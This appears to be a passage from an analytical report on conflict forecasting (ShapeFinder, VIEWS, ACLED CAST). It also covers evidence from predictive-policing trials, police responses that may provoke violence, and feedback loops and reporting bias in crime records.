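| Pattern | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
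|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A shares no active cell with B or C, so both are equally different from it in a cell-by-cell comparison. B is the better match by earth mover's distance, which is 2 from A to B, because all the earth has to move two cells, and 4 from A to C, because it has to move four.

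Schincariol gives a larger example with three patterns, each covering 25 cells over three months. The first two change in similar ways, and the third stays constant. A standard measure, which adds up each month's deaths with more weight for central cells, wrongly places the third pattern closer to the first (a distance of 5.13, against 8.57 for the second). It reduces each month to a single number, so very different maps can get nearly the same total. By the earth mover's distance, the second pattern is closer to the first (0.229, against 0.298 for the third).

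ShapeFinder also has to combine distance and time in one number, which caused trouble in the nearest-neighbour model. All three axes have the same length, so 12 months count as much as the full width of the zone. A month therefore equals about 50 km in a zone 600 km wide, and about 100 km in a zone twice as wide. Switching from kilometres to miles does not change this rate, but it has no more basis in evidence about violence than the rate of one day to one kilometre.

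A past pattern counts as a match if its earth mover's distance is below 0.15 and it has nearly the same number of active points, meaning cells with deaths in a given month. The limit is about 5%, so a pattern with 40 active points can match only patterns with 39 to 42. The number of deaths does not matter, so a small insurgency can match a major war. Schincariol calls this the model's main assumption and accepts that it needs more study at this scale. In the data, more similar patterns did tend to have more similar aftermaths, which the method depends on.

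### The test against VIEWS

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Each month, VIEWS forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It combines the forecasts of several machine-learning models (an ensemble) and uses many kinds of data besides past violence, such as economic conditions, climate and political institutions.

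*The geometry of conflict* compares the two systems in Africa and the Middle East over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. ShapeFinder had the lower squared error in more than 62% of about 6,000 cases, each covering one cell in one period, but many of these gains were small. VIEWS did better in northern Iraq, in the Central African Republic and on the border between Chad and Nigeria, while ShapeFinder did better in Yemen, Syria, central Ethiopia and much of Nigeria.

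The difference was larger for whole zones. Across 111 conflict zones, VIEWS's error in the total number of deaths was typically about twice ShapeFinder's, assuming that the paper uses natural logarithms. The zone-level result matters more to an aid agency, which can usually still use a forecast that places deaths in a neighbouring cell. A cell-by-cell score counts that error twice, once for the deaths predicted in the wrong cell and once for those missed in the right one.

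Most of ShapeFinder's advantage came from zones where VIEWS predicted too many deaths. On the border between Kenya and Somalia, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, spread widely around the previous year's fighting. ShapeFinder seems better at predicting where in a zone the violence will concentrate and when it is likely to die down.

The comparison was not quite fair to VIEWS. As Schincariol points out, its developers had tuned it for forecasts up to 36 months ahead, and a version tuned for six months might have done much better. VIEWS also published its forecasts before the events, while Schincariol ran ShapeFinder afterwards, probably with records that UCDP had since corrected. The 6,000 cases all come from ShapeFinder's active zones, which covered about 12% of the region's cells at any one time. ShapeFinder predicts no deaths in the other cells, where the two systems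 performed almost equally well.

### Sudden escalation and new wars

Both systems badly underestimated sudden escalations, mainly those in which more than three times as many people died in the six months after the forecast as in the whole previous year. The monthly death rate in these cases rose more than sixfold.

Part of the reason is how ShapeFinder chooses its forecast. If it finds three past matches, of which two faded away and one became a much larger war, it forecasts the average of the two that faded. It can report the third as a scenario with a one-in-three chance, but that scenario did not count in the test. A majority vote among nearest neighbours loses warnings the same way. Schincariol suggests forecasting a range of outcomes with their probabilities instead, which would keep the warning.

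The rarity of deaths makes the problem worse. Only 0.2% of observations, each covering one cell for one month, include any deaths. A model therefore has few escalations to learn from, and predicting zero is almost always right.

The method cannot predict outbreaks in peaceful regions, because a region without recent deaths has no pattern to match. ShapeFinder can predict deaths in a quiet cell only if the cell is inside an active zone. To measure how much this misses, Schincariol drew zones from each 12-month period between 2012 and 2023 and checked the following six months. On average, about 10% of deaths and 25% of active cells fell outside the zones. The worst failure was in late 2020, when war broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, after a period with very few deaths.

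A 10% loss is more serious than it sounds for a statistical model, because it includes the cases in which a warning could be most useful. A government doesn't need a model to expect more deaths in an existing war, but it might prevent some deaths if it knew six months in advance that a new war was likely.

### Can anything beat "more of the same"?

PRIO and its partners have held two public contests in forecasting deaths from armed conflict. In the first, teams predicted how the number of deaths would change. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of "no change" everywhere, and that even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places.

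For the second contest, 13 teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. Some forecasts covered every country, while others covered the cells of Africa and the Middle East. Teams gave a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, rather than a single number. ShapeFinder's developers entered its country version.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast's probabilities are from what happened. Lower is better, and for a forecast of one number the score is the size of the error. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with a forecast that gives a 10% chance of 101 deaths and a 90% chance of none. The other rows and the last column below extend their example to a place where a month with 101 deaths happens one time in 100.

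| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly no deaths | 0 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 1% chance of 101 deaths | 0.01 | 98.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% chance of 101 deaths | 1.01 | 81.81 | 1.82 |

The second forecast gets the risk exactly right but scores only 1% better than a forecast of no danger. Forecasts with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. The third forecast scores much worse than the forecast of no danger, although a government might well prefer an exaggerated warning to none.

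Before judging the entries, the organisers scored some simple baselines on the years 2018 to 2023:

| Baseline | Average CRPS for countries | Average CRPS for cells |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| About the same as the last known month | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Each of the past 12 months is equally likely to repeat | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| The same, but including the neighbouring cells | – | 0.45 |

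The last known month is a poor guide mainly because of 2023. Forecasts for that year used data up to October 2022, shortly before the war in Tigray ended, so they probably projected its enormous death toll through all of 2023. Using twelve months of history reduces the effect of a single extreme month, and this was the best baseline for countries. Even a forecast of no deaths anywhere was hard to beat for cells.

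In the contest itself, the 12-month baseline led the rankings for both countries and cells in February 2025, partway through the forecast year, according to PRIO. It uses no theory and no information about politics or the economy, and it gives a country with no deaths in the past year zero chance of war.

More complex models can improve on it. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, describe models that finished first among the teams' entries for cells. The models first estimate the chance of any deaths in a cell and then, separately, how many there might be. The main model scored about 3% better than forecasting no deaths, averaged over the six earlier test years. Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated data to show that such small gains probably reflect real improvements in places with conflict, and the 1% example above also suggests this.

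The models were better at predicting where people would die than when. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the main model put the chance of any deaths below 1%, but a significant number of people died. It also assigned a raised risk to many cells near active fighting where nothing happened.

### The case for using past violence alone

Chadefaux and Schincariol argue in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) that forecasters should expect simple models to do well. In their tests across several countries, models that used only recent violence matched or beat more complex ones, and adding data on lasting social and political conditions often made no difference or made the forecasts worse. They think this is because violence provokes more violence. It comes in bursts as each side reacts to the other, while conditions such as poverty change too slowly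 to explain why one month is deadlier than the next.

Other results support them, though two of the main examples are comparisons with older versions of VIEWS. The model in *The Currents of Conflict*, which uses only the history of conflict, came within 0.017 of the best VIEWS ensemble on AUROC for 2015 to 2017. The model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) also uses only the history of conflict. It did better than the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence tested, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

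Past deaths may predict future deaths so well partly because they already reflect other causes. If poverty and weak government helped to start a war, their effects show up in the death toll, and a forecaster gains little by adding them as separate variables. As with self-exciting models of crime, accurate forecasts do not prove that violence causes more violence.

The argument is also much stronger for existing wars than for new ones. Average scores depend mostly on places where people are already dying, since these produce nearly all the large errors. In a country at peace, the recent death toll is zero whether or not a war is coming, so any warning must come from other sources, such as news reports of rising tension. One team in the contest used topics from a large collection of news articles for this purpose.

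### Forecasts in practical use

ACLED, the source of the American data, runs its own forecasting system, the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which predicts numbers of events, not deaths. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system covers battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every province of every country, for each of the next six four-week periods. It combines recent violence with other data, such as peace agreements, population and infant mortality. Each forecast has a high and a low scenario based on how wrong earlier forecasts for the same place would have been. ACLED issues new forecasts weekly and publishes the accuracy of old ones, so users can check whether CAST works in the places they care about.

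VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of the ten for 2023, according to PRIO. These results are hard to judge without a baseline, because major wars often last for years and repeating the previous year's list would probably also get most of the countries right.

The system's predicted death tolls tend to be too low. Late in 2025 it predicted 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026, although UCDP had recorded 59,600 in the first ten months of 2025. The low figure partly reflects the chance that the war would end. At the same time, the forecast for Sudan more than doubled within a month as the situation there got worse. The system evidently updates its forecasts quickly when a conflict worsens, which is useful, but this does not mean it can predict the worsening in advance.

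It is not clear what these forecasts have changed. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, but that its developers rarely learn how. One partial exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts directly into decisions about when to release money for food crises.

### What could carry over to American cities

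ShapeFinder could not be applied directly to American data. Its African and Middle Eastern record contains roughly 11,000 observations with deaths, judging by the 0.2% share, while the American data contain only about 200 fatal incidents. A city with one political killing in a year has no pattern to match, and ShapeFinder would usually discard it as an isolated cell. Attacks by lone gunmen are also more like outbreaks than episodes in a continuing war, so the share of deaths the model could not predict would probably be far higher than 10%.

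CAST covers the United States, but its smallest unit there is the state. It uses riots as an input but does not forecast them. It would have used Portland's street clashes in 2020 to forecast armed attacks in Oregon, not further clashes in the city.

Matching past conflicts might work better for forecasting runs of clashes than for forecasting deaths. Suppose a city has had three nights of violence, each worse than the last. An analyst could find other cities where clashes began in the same way, then count how often they ended within a week and how often someone died. This would help a police department decide how long to keep extra officers and ambulances available. The department could also learn from distant cities, whereas the nearest-neighbour model uses distant incidents only if they are recent. The analyst would need daily counts from many such episodes, probably including some from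 earlier decades or other countries. Nobody knows whether a week of riots in Paris, for example, is a good guide to a week of riots in Portland.

The VIEWS contest's methods would be easier to adopt. A police department could require forecast vendors to submit predictions before the events and to beat a 12-month baseline, which here would be the share of the city's incidents over the past year that were fatal.

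## Have police prevented violence by acting on forecasts?

The main field trials do not show that police have prevented violence by acting on short-term forecasts. Most of the trials concerned burglary and theft. Only the Philadelphia trial tested violent crime, and it recorded too few cases to show an effect either way. The evidence on political violence comes from insurgencies, where attacks sometimes increased after police or soldiers had acted.

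Acting on an accurate forecast does not always prevent violence, because officers may patrol the right street and deter nobody. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe said that effective predictive policing needs both accurate predictions and well-implemented responses. A successful patrol can also make a correct forecast look wrong, so accuracy is best measured when officers do not act on the forecast.

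### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested the accuracy of forecasts in Kent, in south-east England, without showing them to officers. Their self-exciting model and a police analyst each picked twenty squares, 150 metres wide, for every shift in two police areas. Over 58 days, the model's squares contained 9.8% of the recorded crimes in Maidstone and the analyst's contained 6.8%. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. The squares covered only about 0.1% of each area, so both the model and the analyst did far better than chance.

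In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the model predicted 4.7% of crimes and the analyst 2.1%. The analyst was a weak benchmark there, since a simple map of the past week's crimes would have predicted 2.9%. About 62% of the model's squares were the same a month later, so much of its success probably came from finding places that are always risky.

The Los Angeles trial also tested whether acting on the forecasts reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. It covered 510 days in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received the model's map or the analyst's, and the officers did not know there were two kinds of map. They patrolled the squares when they had time, for an average of 31 minutes per square per day.

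Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the model's maps reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The 7.4% comes from a regression of each day's crimes on the minutes officers spent in the squares, not from a comparison of the randomly assigned days. The regression found about one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the maps but not the time officers spent patrolling. Officers went to the squares when they had no calls to answer, so a day with a lot of crime may have left them less time for patrols. Crime would then look lower on days with more patrolling even if the patrols prevented nothing.

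The paper's counts allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of day:

| Division | Crimes per day with the model's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

There was about 1% less crime on the model's days, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6% in either direction, so this gives no sign that the more accurate map prevented more crime. The regression doesn't show this either, because the difference between its estimates for the two maps is only about 0.8 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for a ratio of about two. These results do not show that the patrols were useless, since officers patrolled on both kinds of day.

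The claimed reduction of 4.3 crimes a week is also large for such small areas. In Southwest, the model's squares had 46 crimes, or fewer than three a week, in the 117 days when officers were following the analyst's map. Patrols there could have prevented 4.3 a week only by also deterring many crimes outside the squares. Mohler and colleagues think this can happen, because an offender who sees an officer may avoid committing crimes for hours. When officers patrolled the model's squares, on another 117 days, 38 crimes occurred in them. That is 17% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

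Mohler and one co-author had founded the model's vendor, PredPol, and three other co-authors sat on its advisory board, as they disclose in the paper. These ties are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the trial.

### Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial in 2012, which RAND, an American research institute, assessed in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). A statistical model flagged blocks with at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. Three districts, chosen at random from matched groups, sent overtime patrols to the flagged blocks. Three other districts sent overtime patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered. The trial therefore compared patrols guided by a forecast with patrols guided by an ordinary crime map.

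Over seven months, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district where police used the forecasts and by 24 in the other districts, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or considerable harm. RAND calculated that the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a fall in crime only if the fall was about 30% or more.

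The districts also carried out the programme differently. Their commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree what officers should do in the flagged blocks, but they never did. One command used two-officer cars that were exempt from ordinary calls and questioned people about property crime. The other used single-officer cars that still had to answer calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month at the start to just over 400.

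In the first four months, property crime in the more active command's two districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. In November and December, the two districts did worse than the comparison districts. RAND warns against attributing the early fall to the programme, partly because crime in the two groups had sometimes diverged just as much in earlier years.

Officers seem to have learned little from the forecasts. The flagged blocks hardly changed from month to month, and when shown a new map, some officers said they already knew where the hotspots were. They thought the programme's main value was the time it gave them to talk to residents and collect information, which is a benefit of the patrols rather than the forecasts.

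### Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, compared several responses to the same kind of forecast. Each day, a commercial program called HunchLab picked three squares, about 150 metres wide, in each of 20 police districts for one eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly assigned five districts to each of four conditions:

- Police worked as usual, without access to the forecasts.
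- Officers heard about the squares at roll call and paid attention to them when they could.
- A marked police car patrolled the squares and did little else.
- An unmarked car with plain-clothes officers did the same.

The trial covered property crime for about three months in the summer of 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter. With marked cars, property crime in and around the squares was 31% lower than in the comparison districts, but the plausible range runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. The other two responses produced no reduction.

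Compared with the comparison districts, violent crime was 24% higher where police used marked cars, 56% higher where officers were only told about the squares, and 4% higher where police used unmarked cars. None of these differences was statistically significant. Ratcliffe and colleagues warn that percentages exaggerate changes in such small numbers of crimes, and nothing else in the trial suggests that the patrols caused violence.

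Patrolling was modest. Observers joined 101 shifts and found that at least half of the cars were in the target areas for only about three and a half hours out of eight. An earlier experiment in Philadelphia used far more officers. They patrolled 60 violent hotspots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23% lower than in similar places without the patrols. Its hotspots came from three years of records and stayed fixed. The experiment is good evidence that police can reduce crime in places with a long history of it, but few departments could keep up patrols on that scale.

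### Warning the neighbours of burgled homes

Police can also respond to a near-repeat forecast by helping residents protect themselves. *Interrupting ‘Near Repeat’ Burglary Patterns* (Amendola, Groff and Taniguchi, 2018) describes a trial in Baltimore County, Maryland, and Redlands, California. After a burglary, a computer randomly assigned the surrounding area to receive visits or not. In 190 areas, uniformed volunteers gave neighbours advice and offered to check their security, ideally within 24 hours of the report. Another 185 areas received ordinary policing.

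In the next two weeks, Baltimore County had one further burglary in the visited areas and seven in the others, while Redlands had one and three. Amendola and colleagues found no significant effect at either site. Combining the sites gives 2 burglaries against 10, a split that would occur by chance only about 3 or 4% of the time. This is encouraging, but two weeks gave the most favourable result of the several overlapping periods they tested, and there was no clear effect after four, eight or twelve weeks.

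In Operation Swordfish, police in Birmingham, England, visited burgled homes and their eight nearest neighbours. They handed out inexpensive equipment such as light timers and window chimes. The trial randomly assigned 46 neighbourhoods to either these visits or ordinary policing. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, burglary fell significantly among neighbours in low-crime areas, but not among neighbours in high-crime areas or at the burgled homes in either type of area. This is weak evidence that the visits prevented burglary, because only one of the four results was significant.

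Unlike patrols, these visits do little harm when the forecast is wrong. A resident who fits a better lock loses little if no burglar comes. In the American trial, most people who answered a survey said they were no more worried about burglary than before, although fewer than 10% of those asked replied.

### Why effects on rare events are hard to detect

The table shows how few crimes occurred in the comparison areas, where police did not act on the forecasts.

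| Crime | Areas and period | Crimes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime, Philadelphia | 5 areas, 90 shifts each | 68 | One per area every 7 shifts |
| Violent crime, Philadelphia | 5 areas, 92 shifts each | 24 | One per area every 19 shifts |
| Further burglaries, Baltimore County | 120 areas, 2 weeks each | 7 | One for every 17 areas |
| Further burglaries, Redlands | 65 areas, 2 weeks each | 3 | One for every 22 areas |

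If a marked car prevented a quarter of violent crime, which would be an excellent result, five areas in Philadelphia would have 18 violent crimes in three months instead of 24. But the difference between two counts of this size has a standard deviation of √(24 + 18), or about 6.5. Chance alone would often produce a difference of six, so the trial would probably miss the effect.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study would need about 220 violent crimes in its comparison areas. That would take three months in about 46 districts without the patrols and 46 with them, and Philadelphia has only 22 districts. The study would actually need to be larger still, because districts differ and crimes cluster.

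A trial that counted political killings would take much longer, because the American data contain only about 43 fatal incidents a year. Suppose police in a randomly chosen half of the country adopted a response that prevented a quarter of the fatal incidents there. Detecting that reduction would take about ten years, during which the other half would record about 220 fatal incidents. By then the model, the police and the kinds of violence would all have changed.

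A department could learn more quickly by measuring something that happens more often. It could judge medical cover, for example, by how quickly injured people receive treatment, whether or not they were likely to die. Faster treatment of serious wounds would be a good reason to expect that the cover saves lives, though it would not show this directly.

Reviews of policing support sending patrols to particular places. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024) concludes that patrols prevent more crime when police direct them to specific places at specific times. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the evidence for policing hotspots as among the strongest in criminology, but the results of place-based prediction as mixed. This matches the trials. Patrolling dangerous places can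 work, but it is still unclear whether a daily forecast improves on a good map of past crime.

### When a response may provoke violence

Sending more police to places where political violence is forecast can increase the violence, even if the forecast is right. A patrol car may deter a burglar, but riot police may make demonstrators angrier, and insurgents may treat police as targets.

*The exacerbating effect of police presence* (2019) argues that police presence led to more attacks by the Naxals, a Maoist insurgent movement, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh than would otherwise have occurred, at least in the short term. The paper uses ten years of police records that give the time and place of each attack and whether police were present. It extends the self-exciting model to more than one kind of event, so that attacks with police present can affect later violence differently from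 attacks without them.

The claim that police prevented violence is causal, but nobody assigned police to attacks at random. Suppose police have no effect on violence and send more officers to areas where fighting is getting worse. They are present at 20 of 100 attacks in quiet periods, which are each followed by an average of 0.2 more attacks, and at 80 of 100 attacks during insurgent offensives, which are each followed by an average of 0.8 more. Attacks with police present would then be followed by an average of 0.68 more attacks and those without police by 0.32, so police would appear to more than double the violence.

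Police records could add to the problem, because officers who are already in an area may hear about later attacks that would otherwise go unrecorded. The study also concerns police at attacks that took place, so it cannot show how many attacks an earlier patrol might have prevented. More convincing evidence would come from cases in which police were absent for an unrelated reason, such as a flood that closed the roads.

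*Space-Time Modeling of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency in Iraq* (2012) compares the times and places of roadside bombs with those of operations by the American-led coalition in the first six months of 2005. There were more attacks nearby in the medium to long term after operations that did not separate insurgents well from other people. There seemed to be fewer after operations that targeted insurgents more precisely and reduced their capacity to attack.

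Operations that harm or humiliate bystanders could plausibly help insurgents find recruits, while capturing a bomb-maker would not. But commanders choose operations based on what they know, and a precise raid usually requires a tip from someone local. People may be readier to give one where the insurgents are already losing support, so attacks there might have fallen without the raid. The same study found that operations followed bombings somewhat more often than chance would predict, so the violence also influenced the operations.

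Both results give a police department reason to consider whether its response could make violence more likely, a possibility that researchers testing burglary patrols rarely have to consider. The results are not a sound basis for estimating the effect of American police attending a march, because both insurgencies involved organised armed groups that attacked repeatedly.

### Police and crowds

Research on crowds suggests a similar distinction between targeted and indiscriminate force. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Clifford Stott attribute escalation to how police treat people who have done nothing wrong. If a few people throw bottles and officers charge the whole crowd, peaceful members may start to see the police as the enemy and side with the bottle-throwers.

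During the 2004 European football championship in Portugal, police in the host cities kept riot units mostly out of sight while officers in ordinary uniform talked to fans. Stott and colleagues found very little disorder among England supporters in those cities. The main riots involving England fans took place in Albufeira, a beach resort where a different police force used more confrontational tactics. This difference fits the theory, though late-night drinking in the resort could explain part of it.

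The clashes in Minnesota in January 2026 are just as hard to interpret, because the killings of Good and Pretti might have made protesters angry enough to confront any police force.

Keeping officers away can be dangerous too. At the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, police failed to keep marchers and counter-protesters apart, and the two sides fought in the streets. Later that day a man drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. An independent review criticised the police for their planning and for not stepping in. How officers act, and towards whom, probably matters more than how many there are, so the crowd research is not simply a case for sending fewer.

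### Which responses a weak forecast can justify

A simple calculation shows when a heavy deployment would do more harm than good. Let p be the chance that a march turns violent with ordinary policing, r the share of that violence that the deployment would prevent, and q the chance that it would provoke violence at a march that would otherwise stay peaceful. The deployment reduces violence only if

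p × r > (1 − p) × q

Suppose a police deployment would prevent violence at a third of the marches that would otherwise turn violent, but provoke it at 3% of those that would otherwise stay peaceful. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones well. If 6% of marches would turn violent without police, deploying them at 100 marches would prevent violence at two and provoke it at about 2.8. Deployment would reduce the number of violent marches only if more than about 8% would otherwise turn violent.

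The nearest-neighbour model is meant to forecast P(death | incident), not p. If the violence that police provoke is as likely to kill as the violence they prevent, this probability multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels out. A forecast of deaths means more lives are at stake, but even a perfect version of the model could not show whether sending more officers would make deaths more or less likely.

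The forecast is more relevant to medical cover, because an ambulance is needed only if something goes wrong. In the earlier example, a planned march had about a 2.4% chance of a fatal incident if the better of the two fictional models gave an alarm. A department that sent a crew to every march with an alarm would therefore cover about 40 marches for each one that had a fatal incident. That may be worthwhile if the crew can wait a few streets away and still answer other emergencies. The crew would also help people with non-fatal injuries.

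Police need even less support from a forecast to justify talking with organisers. The two can agree on a route, exchange phone numbers and decide what to do if an armed group appears. This takes so few resources that a department could do it before any large march. The talks can also improve the estimate of p by providing information that the model lacks, such as whether a hostile group plans to attend. Barriers against vehicles and checks on overlooking rooftops are more expensive, but they also protect people without confronting them. The choice between them should depend on the kind of attack that seems likely, which the forecast does not indicate.

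A weak forecast cannot justify dispersing a peaceful crowd, searching everyone who arrives or placing riot police in front of them. These measures affect many people who pose no danger, and they are the most likely to provoke the violence they are meant to prevent. To use them, police would need specific information about the event, such as a credible threat or a report of someone with a gun. The officers who went to Melissa Hortman's house had that kind of information, which gave them good reason to go armed and at once without a statistical forecast.

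## What happens when police and press records feed the forecast?

Records of violence are incomplete, and forecasts based on them reflect the gaps. If police find much of the crime themselves, a forecast can also lead to records that appear to confirm it, because officers patrol where it predicts crime and record what they see there. Using victims' reports weakens this feedback loop but introduces a different bias, since people in some districts are far less likely to report crimes than people in others. For political violence, the largest gap is probably in non-fatal incidents, which journalists often ignore. This would bias a nearest-neighbour model towards forecasting deaths.

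### Two districts with the same crime

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with exactly the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled North more heavily in the past, so they have 60 recorded crimes there and 40 in South. The loop then works as follows:

1. From these records, the model forecasts more crime in North.
2. Police send more patrols to North.
3. The patrols find crimes there that nobody would otherwise have recorded.
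4. The new records raise the next forecast for North.

The damage depends on how police divide their patrols. The table gives North's share of all recorded crime, which is truly 50%. It assumes that police run ten patrols a week, each patrol finds one crime, and residents report none.

| How police assign patrols | At the start | After 10 weeks | After 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to each district | 60% | 55% | 52% |
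| In proportion to recorded crime | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All to the district with more recorded crime | 60% | 80% | 93% |

Equal patrols slowly correct the error, while proportional patrols preserve it. The third rule makes the error grow. This rule is the closest to real practice, because software such as PredPol flags a fixed number of squares with the highest forecasts and ignores the rest.

### Drug crime in Oakland

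The best-known demonstration is from Oakland, California, where Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published formula to police records of drug crime. They chose drugs because a national health survey estimates drug use independently of the police. They combined the survey with a simulated population of Oakland and estimated that drug use was about equally common across the city. Yet two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

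In a simulation of every day of 2011, the formula mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This disparity arose without a feedback loop, because the formula reproduced the pattern in the records. Lum and Isaac then added a loop by assuming that patrols raise recorded crime by 20% wherever they go, and the gap between the forecasts for targeted and other places widened over the year.

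The simulation assumes the 20% effect, so it shows what would follow from such an effect but does not measure its size. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study did not use PredPol's predictions, and the company says it does not forecast drug crime. Lum replies to such objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that any records will mislead a model if they cover some neighbourhoods better than others. This is a sound general warning, but the loop is probably much weaker for burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

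Another objection is that the estimates place drug crime where users live. Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. The other incidents include dealing, which may be concentrated on a few streets, so part of the 200-fold gap could be real.

### How far can the loop run?

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the loop mathematically. They represented the records as coloured balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day a police officer draws a ball at random, visits the district of that colour and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

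If both districts have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this, and North's long-run share of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting records. If North starts with 60 of the 100 records, its share averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely, from no patrols in North to all of them.

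If the rates differ, all patrols eventually go to the district with more crime, even if a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. But this can take a very long time. A rough calculation for these rates, starting from equal records, shows that the total number of records would have to grow about 70-fold before the split between the districts reached 60:40, and billions-fold before it reached 90:10.

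A model that gives older records less weight can concentrate patrols in one region much sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland regions using the same drug data, with each record losing 1% of its weight a day. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols went to the busier region, although it had only 57% of the drug crime.

In the urn model, reports from residents gradually cancel the influence of the starting records, provided that residents report crime at its true rate. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland region about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the error completely, but in this case they remove most of it. In simulations, however, PredPol's forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

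Most crime records begin with a report from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures in which victims or witnesses report about 80% of known crimes and police at the scene about 6%. The feedback loop between policing and crime records should therefore be strongest for offences that the public rarely reports, such as drug possession.

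Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police spend 90% of their days in North, they will find nine times as many crimes there as in South, even if the districts are identical. The correction therefore discards, at random, 90% of the crimes that patrols discover in North and 10% of those they discover in South. North then adds 0.9 × 0.1 of its crimes to the data and South adds 0.1 × 0.9, the same share. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true split of crime between the districts. A department could use the method only if its records showed which crimes officers had found themselves. The method also assumes that patrols and residents record crime in proportion to the true amount, which Ensign and colleagues accept is doubtful.

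### When victims do not report

Unequal reporting can distort a forecast even without feedback. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a survey of about 10,000 residents to simulate six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia. Between 13% and 33% of victims had reported the crime to police, depending on the district. They trained a self-exciting model on the reported crimes alone and flagged, for each day, the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares with the highest forecasts.

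In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime in half a year, the highest share of any district, but only 13% of victims reported it, the lowest rate. The model flagged only about a fifth as many squares there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, the model flagged 26% too many squares. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A simple moving average made much the same errors, so they came from the records and not from the choice of model.

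Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, an obvious correction, gave most districts roughly the right number of flagged squares but often flagged the wrong ones. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that police would need a reporting rate for every square, which would take hundreds of local surveys.

Areas with poor records would get too many patrols in Oakland and too few in Bogotá. American police departments also can't assume that victims in Black neighbourhoods report less often. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which 44% of assaults were reported when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations.

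### Arrests in Los Angeles

These are all simulations, but Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for bias in real arrests during the Los Angeles trial. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the model's map and days when they used an analyst's, either across whole police divisions or within the flagged squares.

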